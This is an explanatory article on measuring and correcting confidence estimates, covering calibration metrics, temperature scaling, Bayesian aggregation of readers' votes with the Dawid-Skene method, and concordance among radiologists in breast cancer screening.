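# How to estimate confidence in an answer: agreement among independent readers, model token probabilities and self-reported confidence

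## What is a confidence figure, and how is it tested?

A confidence figure is a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Weather forecasters use such figures ("a 60% chance of rain"), and some of the standard tests come from forecasting. Confidence figures are also useful when people label data or a language model answers a question. (A language model is a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token.) Someone who knows only that 70% of the answers are right still needs a way to decide which ones to act on and which to check.

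Take a lease under which the tenant may leave at the end of any calendar quarter, on at least two months' notice. The tenant gives notice on 10 February. When does the lease end? Three readers get the clause and the question, and none of them sees what the others write. Two answer 30 June and one answers 31 March. A language model gets the same text and also answers 30 June. That answer now has three figures:

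- The vote share is the fraction of readers who gave the answer: two out of three, or 0.67.
- The token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the text "30 June", given the text before it. Suppose it is 0.84.
- The self-reported confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Suppose it writes "95%".

The vote share is the share of readers who gave the answer, the token probability is how likely the model is to produce particular text next, and the self-reported figure is more text the model generates. None of them is defined as the probability that the answer is right, so testing is needed to find out whether any of them works as one.

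The reference answer, the one counted as correct in the test, is 30 June because 31 March is less than two months away, so the model was right. But one right answer isn't enough to show whether 0.67, 0.84 or 0.95 was the best number to put on it. A test needs many answers, each with a score and a mark for right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply both. They also read the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

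### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be tested for calibration and for ranking. It is well calibrated if its values match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A score ranks answers well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whether or not those values match observed frequencies.

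Calibration matters to anyone who has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without it on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. The best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, and if the forecast is calibrated, you can apply that rule directly to the forecast probability. Someone who has time to check only 20 answers out of 100 needs good ranking to pick the right 20.

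Here are 100 invented answers, 70 of them right, with a score that takes three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07, so a confidence figure from this score is off by seven percentage points on average.

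The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping the answers, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared differences in the three groups add up to 6.9, 6.6 and 4.6, and the total of 18.1 over 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.181.

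If the same 100 answers are instead scored 0.99 for each of the 70 right answers and 0.90 for each of the 30 wrong ones, the ranking is perfect, because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But the calibration is poor, because answers with a confidence of 0.90 are never right. ECE rises to 0.28 and the Brier score to 0.243. A user who took the scores at face value would trust all 100 answers, even though a cutoff between 0.90 and 0.99 would pick out every error.

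AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this second kind of quality. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. Under the three-level score, the right answer scores higher in 1,197 pairs and ties in 616, so AUROC is (1,197 + 308) / 2,100, or 0.72.

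AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare scores on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because models often state their confidence on the wrong scale, and because agreement among a few sampled answers can take only a few values.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the least confident answers are dropped. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. With the three-level score, keeping only the 0.9 group leaves 8 errors in 50 answers, or 16%. Adding the 0.6 group raises this to 17 in 80, about 21%, and keeping every answer gives the overall rate of 30%.

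| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Errors, 50 kept | Errors, 80 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.07 | 0.181 | 0.72 | 16% | 21% |
| Perfect ranking (0.99, 0.90) | 0.28 | 0.243 | 1.00 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 30% | 30% |

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this area puts too much weight on errors made with high confidence. Such an error stays in the kept set at almost every coverage, and it makes up a large share of that set when few answers are kept. They propose dividing the number of kept errors by the number of all answers instead of kept answers (8%, 17% and 30% for the three-level score). This change reordered the compared methods on five of their six datasets.

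### A calibrated score can be useless

The last row of the table shows a score that ignores the answer and is always 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated because 70% of the answers are right, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so using it to choose which answers to drop leaves the error rate unchanged on average. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated the same thing with a million answers, half of them right. A constant score of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

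The Brier score does notice. It splits into three parts, a result that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. Reliability, despite its name, is an error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. For the three-level score the sum is 0.21 − 0.0343 + 0.0053 = 0.181, as before. The constant score has no reliability error and no resolution, so its sum is 0.21. ECE measures only the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the constant score does better on ECE alone.

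This happens with real models too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right only 28% of the time, and stated confidence, once adjusted, mostly stayed close to that rate, so it looked well calibrated for much the same reason as the constant does. In nine of ten combinations of model and question set, adjusted stated confidence never went above 0.50.

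### How far to trust a measured ECE

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the person measuring it groups the answers. If we merge the top two groups of the three-level score, the resulting group of 80 answers has an average confidence of 0.7875, and 63 of the answers are right, which is also 0.7875. The overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.6 cancel out exactly, so ECE drops from 0.07 to 0.01 although no score has changed.

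The position of the boundaries can matter even more than their number. Suppose half of 100 answers are right, and each right answer has a confidence of 0.501 and each wrong one 0.499. With ten groups of equal width, a boundary at 0.5 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and ECE is about 0.5. With fifteen, all the answers fall in one group, and ECE is zero. Real data are rarely this extreme, but Gopalan and Hu consider it a flaw of ECE that a tiny change in the scores can cause a large change in the error.

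Small tests tend to make well-calibrated scores look miscalibrated. Suppose a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, and a test includes ten answers with that score. Seven right answers would give a gap of zero, but six or eight are nearly as likely, and a gap in either direction counts as positive. The average measured gap is therefore about 0.11. With a thousand answers it would be about 0.012. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier, measured it on 200 examples with the usual 15 equal-width groups, and repeatedly got a large ECE. Groups with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results.

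*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect in one language model on 771 sentences. The average ECE was 0.263 across random subsets of 50 sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.038, and 0.240 across subsets of 500, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The smaller standard deviation at 500 is partly an artefact, because subsets that large must overlap when drawn from 771 sentences. Even so, a difference in ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 between two methods means very little when each has been tested on 50 questions.

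### Recalibration

If a score ranks well but its numbers are off, a formula can correct the numbers. That is recalibration, and its simplest common form is temperature scaling. For a single confidence p, the corrected value is

q = σ(logit(p) / T)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the result back into a probability. T is the temperature, a positive number. With T = 2 the formula takes the square root of the odds: 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. Any T above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and any T below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. For a model choosing among several options, the same method raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

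T has to be chosen using answers known to be right or wrong, because otherwise we can't tell an overconfident score from a good one. The usual method takes a fresh set of these marked answers and picks the T that minimises the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what turned out to be true). Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting T alone, without changing any of the classifier's predictions.

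A marked set that is too small, though, may contain no errors. The log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit drives every confidence to certainty. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) suggests forbidding any T below 1 as a simple safeguard.

Temperature scaling also never moves a score across 0.5. For the perfect ranking above, the best T is about 2.6, which lowers 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.70, so the wrong answers still look more likely right than wrong. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another, can shift the whole scale and would separate the two groups completely. But neither formula can improve the order. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any strictly increasing correction of a single score leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. This is a good reason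 to care about ranking first, because marked answers can be used to fix a bad scale, but no such correction can make a score informative if it is the same for every answer.

The larger problem is that a correction may not work on questions unlike those used to produce it. Guo and colleagues assumed that the marked answers and the later ones come from the same source, but in use they often don't. Afrin and Shihab prove that marked answers to the old questions, plus unmarked answers to the new ones, cannot guarantee calibration on the new ones. Suppose the new answers all look alike and have the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are right. The unmarked answers are the same in both cases, so any method must output the same number for both, and that number will be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

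The researchers also tested how often a correction fitted in one field does harm in another. Eight small language models rated answers in eight fields, from arithmetic to summarising, and the researchers applied the corrections from each field to every other, 448 transfers in all. A temperature from the old field made the Brier score worse in 13% of transfers, and Platt scaling made it worse in 34%. A temperature fitted on sixteen marked answers from the new field made it worse in 9%. The difference between 9% and 13% is well within the error margins, but Platt scaling, which has an extra number to fit, clearly transferred worse. On average, the transferred temperature still helped a good deal because the raw scores were so poor.

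An average such as expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the errors that matter most. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a test on chest X-rays in which temperatures fitted on one collection of images were applied unchanged to another. ECE did not improve consistently, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they increased the model's confidence in every confident prediction, including the wrong ones.

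A correction to a confidence figure can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the questions, the model and its answers fixed and varied only the prompt under which they read the token probability. A correction fitted under one prompt did not work under the other.

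## How is agreement among readers turned into a probability?

In the lease example, two of the three readers answered 30 June, so that answer had a vote share of 0.67. But if the readers worked independently and each is usually right, the probability that the answer is correct is higher than 0.67. We can calculate it with Bayes' rule if we know roughly how accurate the readers are. The agreement statistics that researchers usually publish describe a whole set of answers, so we can't use them to get the probability that a single answer is correct.

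### Agreement over a whole dataset

The simplest of these statistics is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, especially when there are few labels to choose from, so the better-known coefficients take the luck out:

coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Agreement can be corrected for chance with the formula (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both have this form, as Passonneau and Carpenter explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), but they compute C differently. Kappa uses each annotator's own label proportions, while alpha uses the proportions in the pooled labels. If one annotator says yes to 60% of the items and the other to 40%, C is 0.48 for kappa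 and 0.50 for alpha.

Both coefficients depend heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 81% of the items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, however many items are truly yes. If half the items are truly yes, kappa is 0.64. If 95% are, kappa drops to 0.25, even though the annotators are just as accurate, because the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 76%. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two annotators who get every yes-or-no item wrong agree perfectly. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that a high coefficient is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

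A coefficient also gives one value for the whole dataset, even when agreement is more reliable on some items than on others. In the dataset with 95% yes items, kappa is 0.25, but the annotators are right 99.9% of the time when both say yes and only 81% of the time when both say no. Yes items are so common that the few both annotators mislabel make up about a fifth of the agreed noes.

### From votes to a probability

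We can use Bayes' rule to turn the readers' votes into a probability for each answer. For each option, we multiply the probability that it was right, as estimated before anyone voted, by the probability of getting exactly these votes if it is right. We then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three readers answer a question with four equally likely options. Each reader, independently of the others, chooses the right option with probability 0.8 and each wrong option with probability 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067. A reader is then 12 times as likely to choose an option if it is right as if it is wrong, so we can give every option a weight of 1 and multiply it by 12 for each vote. With two votes for A and one for B, the weights are 144, 12, 1 and 1. Dividing A's weight by the total gives a probability of 144/158, or about 0.91. With three votes for A, the probability is 1,728/1,731,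 or about 0.998.

Over 1,000 such questions, we would expect roughly the following (where all three readers disagree, we pick one of their answers at random).

| Votes | Questions | Leading answer right | Probability | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 513 | 512 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 2–1 | 421 | 384 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1–1–1 | 66 | 21 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Overall, the leading answer is right 92% of the time, but its vote share averages 82%. The vote share is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.10, even though these readers meet every assumption we made. Nearly all of the gap is in the middle row, where the vote is two to one. Such a vote is wrong only if two readers independently pick the same wrong option, which rarely happens when there are three wrong options.

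The probability that an answer is correct depends on how accurate the readers are. If they are right 60% of the time, a two-to-one answer has a probability of 0.76 and a unanimous one 0.97. If they are right 90% of the time, a two-to-one answer reaches 0.96. The vote share, which is 0.67 for a two-to-one answer and 1 for a unanimous one, can't be the correct probability for both. It is correct for two-to-one answers when readers are right about 52% of the time, but at that accuracy unanimous answers are right only 92% of the time.

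These probabilities also depend on where the errors fall. If the readers are still right 80% of the time but all the errors on a question land on the same tempting option, the two-to-one figure drops from 0.91 to 0.80. The 80% also has to be measured, and a reader who gets 80 out of 100 marked questions right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%. Across that range, the two-to-one figure goes from 0.86 to 0.95.

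With only two options, each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the probability that the majority is right:

P = r·p^m / (r·p^m + (1 − r)·(1 − p)^m)

Here r is the probability of the answer before the vote, p is the accuracy of each reader and m is the winning margin. The vote share doesn't appear in the formula. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The larger jury has a margin of 14, so its verdict is more likely to be right whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the probability that the verdict is right is 0.992 for the unanimous jury and 0.997 for the larger one.

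That is doubtful because the formula takes the 60% as known. A thousand independent jurors with that accuracy would split about 600 to 400, so a vote of 507 to 493 is strong evidence that they are less accurate. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson use the vote to help estimate accuracy, so the size of the jury matters as well as the margin. If we consider every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely before the vote, the unanimous jury's verdict has a probability above 0.999 of being correct, and the split jury's about 0.67.

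The starting probability r can matter just as much. If one patient in 100 has a condition, and a patient tests positive on three independent tests that are each right 80% of the time, the probability that this patient has the condition is only 0.39.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about majorities gives the probability that the majority will be right before anyone has voted, rather than the probability that it is right given how the votes split. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785 for choices between two options. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group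 grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. If each voter is right only 30% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and with eleven voters it is right only 8% of the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who have seen the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, so a secret ballot isn't enough to meet the independence condition. The condition can be relaxed to require independence only among cases with the same evidence and circumstances, but the theorem then needs voters to be right more than half the time in every such group of cases. They probably aren't when a witness lies convincingly, so the two conditions almost never hold together.

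### The Dawid-Skene method

So far we have assumed that every reader has the same, known accuracy. Real readers differ, and some mix up particular labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in patient records, where nobody knows the true answer. Its model has a separate error table for each reader, which gives the probability that the reader will assign each label, given the true label.

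Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two labels, in which label 1 is the true one for only 20% of items.

| Reader | Says 1 when 1 is true | Says 2 when 1 is true | Says 1 when 2 is true | Says 2 when 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Readers 1 and 2 say 1, and reader 3 says 2. The weight of label 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the weight of label 2 is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. So label 1, the majority answer, has a probability of only 0.11. The two votes for label 1 multiply its odds by about four, but reader 3's vote divides them by eight, because reader 3 says 2 with probability 0.80 when 2 is true and only 0.10 when 1 is true.

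This is again just Bayes' rule, and it needs the tables. The Dawid-Skene method estimates them from the votes:

1. Give each item provisional probabilities, usually its vote shares.
2. Treat these as correct, and use them to estimate how common each label is and to fill in each reader's table. An item with a probability of 0.67 for label 1 counts as two thirds of a label-1 item.
3. Use the new tables and label frequencies to recompute the probabilities of every item by Bayes' rule.
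4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This kind of alternation is called expectation-maximisation (EM). It ends with a probability for every label of every item and an error table for every reader.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had independently checked the X-rays for pleural thickening (thickening of the lining around the lungs), and there was no reference diagnosis. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, that radiologists 1 and 3 each missed about a quarter of the cases, and that radiologist 2 missed 36%. The estimated false alarm rates were about 1% for radiologists 1 and 3 and 3.5% for radiologist 2. Bayes' rule converts these estimates into a probability of pleural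 thickening for each combination of votes.

| Who saw thickening | Men | Share of votes for thickening | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Only 2 | 59 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Only 1 | 23 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Only 3 | 21 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| All three | 34 | 1.00 | above 0.999 |

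A man whom only radiologist 1 flagged is more than four times as likely to have the condition as one whom only radiologist 2 flagged, although the vote share is the same. These figures are rough because the standard error on radiologist 2's miss rate is 17 percentage points.

### Why it can work without reference answers

Votes alone can reveal who is accurate, because accurate readers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. For example, three readers might answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, make their mistakes independently, and each be as accurate on yes items as on no items. If a reader's skill is 2 × accuracy − 1, their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any pair of readers, 2 × agreement rate − 1 equals the product of their skills.

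Now suppose we don't know the correct answers or the readers' accuracies, only how often each pair agrees. Readers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, so the products of their skills are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve reader 1 and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of reader 1's skill. Reader 1's skill is therefore 0.8, and their accuracy is 90%.

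Two readers aren't enough to estimate accuracy, because they provide one agreement rate but have two unknown accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* (Walter, 1984) makes this argument for using three observers in medicine. If each reader's accuracy can differ between the two labels, three readers have seven unknowns: the frequency of the condition and two error rates per reader. The eight possible combinations of votes provide exactly seven independent frequencies. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that, with two labels and independent errors, such estimates approach the true values as the number of items grows.

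But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Three readers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as the three above, so the method has to assume that most readers do better than chance. It also has to assume that their errors are independent. If readers 1 and 2 copied each other, the same arithmetic would make both of them 100% accurate, however bad they were, and three readers don't provide enough information to detect this. Walter and Irwig acknowledge that radiologist 2 may look worse than the others partly because radiologists 1 and 3 make the same mistakes. With a fourth reader, there are 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns, so we can check whether the model fits.

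The method also needs a lot of data, because with four labels each reader's table contains 12 numbers to estimate. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that the full model often overfits small datasets, and they describe a simpler version with a single accuracy per reader and evenly spread errors, as in our three-reader example. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the usual estimation often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a reader happens never to have called a label-3 item a 2, the model then rules out label 3 for every item this reader calls a 2, no matter how the others vote. Pullin and colleagues' software reduces this problem by starting each reader off with the equivalent of about eight imaginary answers for each true label, 60% of them right.

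Whether Dawid-Skene beats a simple majority vote depends on the readers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example of each outcome. When readers who answer at random outnumber a few experts, the majority vote is poor, but Dawid-Skene can identify the experts. When some readers are experts on only one type of item, Dawid-Skene gives them most of the weight and gets the other type wrong, so the majority vote does better.

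### Are these probabilities calibrated?

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested vote shares and Dawid-Skene probabilities against reference answers, and they know of no earlier study that did so. They also prove two results for readers who answer independently once the true answer is fixed. First, the probability from Bayes' rule is perfectly calibrated for any number of readers if we compute it with the readers' true error rates. Second, the vote share becomes calibrated as the crowd grows only if the readers' average accuracy approaches 100%. The same holds for weighted votes, as long as no reader keeps a noticeable share of the total weight.

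Suppose 1,000 independent readers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The right answer gets about 700 votes, and almost always between 650 and 750, so the majority is practically never wrong. A calibrated confidence in the majority's answer would be close to 1, but the vote share is about 0.70, and adding readers only brings it closer to 0.70. In such a crowd, the vote share estimates how accurate a typical reader is, and the majority is far more accurate than that.

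Some questions are harder than others, but the theorem assumes that all questions with the same true answer attract the same vote shares, apart from chance. Most real items also get far fewer than 1,000 votes. So we can't tell from theory alone how far off a real vote share is.

The researchers used 39 human-labelled datasets, including ones for image classification, toxic comments and text sentiment. Besides the majority vote and Dawid-Skene, they tested two weighted votes, Wawa (which gives more weight to readers who often agree with the majority) and ZBS. They also tested GLAD, a statistical model that accounts for item difficulty, and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on synthetic votes. The table shows the mean ECE in percent.

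| Method | Unadjusted | After temperature scaling | After averaging and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.98 | 10.64 | 8.48 |
| Wawa | 10.67 | 10.45 | 8.24 |
| ZBS | 10.68 | 10.39 | 8.20 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.58 | 5.88 | 7.17 |
| GLAD | 13.69 | 6.06 | 6.27 |
| CrowdFM | 12.50 | 4.26 | 4.62 |

The unadjusted errors are similar in size, but the majority vote is underconfident, as in the three-reader example, and Dawid-Skene is overconfident. Small datasets inflate ECE, but that isn't the main explanation, because both methods still had errors of about 12% on the 21 datasets with at least 1,000 items.

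On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item, the error of Dawid-Skene fell to 5.44%, while that of the majority vote stayed at 12.31%. Six datasets aren't many, but we would expect this result if Dawid-Skene is overconfident partly because it estimates its tables from too little data. The result also fits the theorem, since adding readers doesn't correct a vote share.

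Temperature scaling more than halved the error of Dawid-Skene but did little for the majority vote, partly because its formula leaves a vote share of 1 unchanged at any temperature. It could raise the confidence of our two-to-one answers from 0.67 to 0.91, but a unanimous answer keeps a confidence of 1 even though it might be wrong.

Singer and colleagues therefore average the probabilities from the majority vote, Dawid-Skene and the method they want to correct, so that the underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel out. They then fit a temperature to the average. In the six large datasets with many labels per item, this cut the majority vote's error from 12.31% to 1.92%, while temperature scaling alone cut it to 4.49%. For Dawid-Skene, temperature scaling alone was better on average. Both corrections need some reference answers, so people who use Dawid-Skene because they have none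 can't apply either.

They also built crowds out of eleven language models: ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. One task, RTE (recognising textual entailment), was to judge whether the second text in each of 800 pairs follows from the first. Ten people had labelled each pair, which allows a direct comparison of human and model crowds. The other task was to answer 265 four-option questions on clinical knowledge. The main results label one set of figures only "LLM crowd", but the appendix reports RTE separately, so that set must belong to the clinical questions.

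| Crowd | Majority vote | Majority vote, scaled | Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, RTE | 16.9 | – | 6.8 | – |
| Models, RTE | 1.98 | 11.86 | 9.15 | 2.03 |
| Models, clinical questions | 9.24 | 5.88 | 17.13 | 12.02 |

On RTE, the method that worked better for people worked worse for models. Temperature scaling made the models' vote share six times worse. Singer and colleagues don't explain this, but unanimous wrong answers may be the cause, because the log loss penalises fully confident errors so heavily that a few of them can distort the fitted temperature. On the clinical questions, scaling helped both methods, but Dawid-Skene remained badly overconfident.

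Two datasets are too few to show how model crowds behave in general. The low error of the models' vote share on RTE is also not necessarily a good sign. Vote shares from independent readers tend to be lower than the majority's true accuracy, and shared mistakes can narrow this gap by making the majority less accurate.

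## How often are human readers right when they agree, and what does their disagreement mean?

To turn votes into a probability, we need to know how accurate the readers are and whether their mistakes are independent. We can check both in breast cancer screening, because two radiologists read each mammogram separately and medical records later show which women had cancer.

### Two radiologists, one mammogram

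Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women screened by BreastScreen Norway, a national programme that invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists each score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, they hold a consensus meeting, with a third radiologist if they can't agree, to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding.

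If we count any score of 2 or higher as a flag, the published numbers give these rates:

| Who flagged the examination | Women | Cancers found at the screening | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 2,327 | 16.4% |
| One radiologist | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% |
| Neither | 437,096 | – | – |

A woman flagged by both readers (a vote share of 1) was more than eight times as likely to have a cancer found as a woman flagged by only one. But only about one in six women flagged by both had a cancer found.

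One reason is that cancer is rare. The screening found cancer in 3,024 women, so the odds were about 1 to 160 before anyone looked at a mammogram. Both radiologists flagged 77% of these women, but they also both flagged 2.5% of the other women. Women in whom the screening found cancer were therefore about 31 times as likely as the others to be flagged by both radiologists. By Bayes' rule, two flags raise the odds of cancer to about 1 to 5, a probability of 16%. If half the women had cancer and the radiologists flagged the same percentages, the probability after two flags would be 97%.

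The other reason is the low threshold. A score of 2 means "probably benign", so two radiologists who both give a 2 agree that the image deserves a discussion, but neither has claimed that the woman has cancer. The 16% is the rate of cancer among such images, not the accuracy of a diagnosis.

Data from the Netherlands show how much the threshold for flagging a mammogram matters. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 mammograms from a region where each radiologist decides directly whether to recall the woman, and one vote for recall is enough. The second radiologist's vote alone led to the recall of 612 women, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. In Norway the rate for a single flag was 1.9%, although screening found cancer almost as often (6.2 per 1,000 women, against 7.0 in the Dutch study). The Dutch radiologists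 voted for recall much less readily than the Norwegians gave a score of 2, so a lone Dutch vote was more likely to indicate cancer.

Thresholds can also change over time. Norwegian radiologists flagged 10.3% of the examinations in the study but only 7.2% in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, and they still found cancer in 0.63% of women. A flag is probably somewhat stronger evidence of cancer today than the table suggests.

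### What a split vote leaves behind

The Norwegian rates are slightly too low, because a woman whose examination the meeting dismissed got no further tests. The meeting dismissed 27,008 of the examinations with one flag and 3,234 of those with two. Of these women, doctors diagnosed cancer in 340 with one flag and 54 with two, at or before the next screening. If all those cancers were already present at the original examination, the rates rise to 2.9% for one flag and 16.8% for two. Some were probably new, so the true rates lie between these and the original ones.

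The meeting did better than a simple count of votes. Among women flagged by only one radiologist, 7.9% of those the meeting recalled had cancer, and 1.3% of those it did not recall were diagnosed with cancer by the next screening. The women it did not recall were still at higher risk than women neither radiologist had flagged, of whom only about 0.5% were diagnosed by the next screening.

Cancers that only one radiologist flagged also tended to be harder to see and less advanced. Their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that both flagged, and they had spread to the lymph nodes less often (16% against 24%). So disagreement here is partly a sign that the image was difficult, and not necessarily that one of the radiologists was careless.

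### Two readers of one image are not independent

The Norwegian table leaves out cancers that neither radiologist flagged, so we can't use it to check whether the radiologists erred independently. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, provide a fuller count for 401,682 women in the English screening programme. Two readers judged each mammogram without knowing each other's decision. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screening, at the next one or in between.

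| Who wanted to recall the woman | Women | Women with cancer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers | 12,667 | 3,251 | 26% |
| One reader | 14,262 | 680 | 4.8% |
| Neither | 374,753 | 2,925 | 0.8% |

These rates are higher than the Norwegian ones, mostly because more of the English women had cancer by this definition (1.7%, against 1.2% in Norway counted the same way). England also screens women every three years instead of every two, which leaves more time for new cancers to appear.

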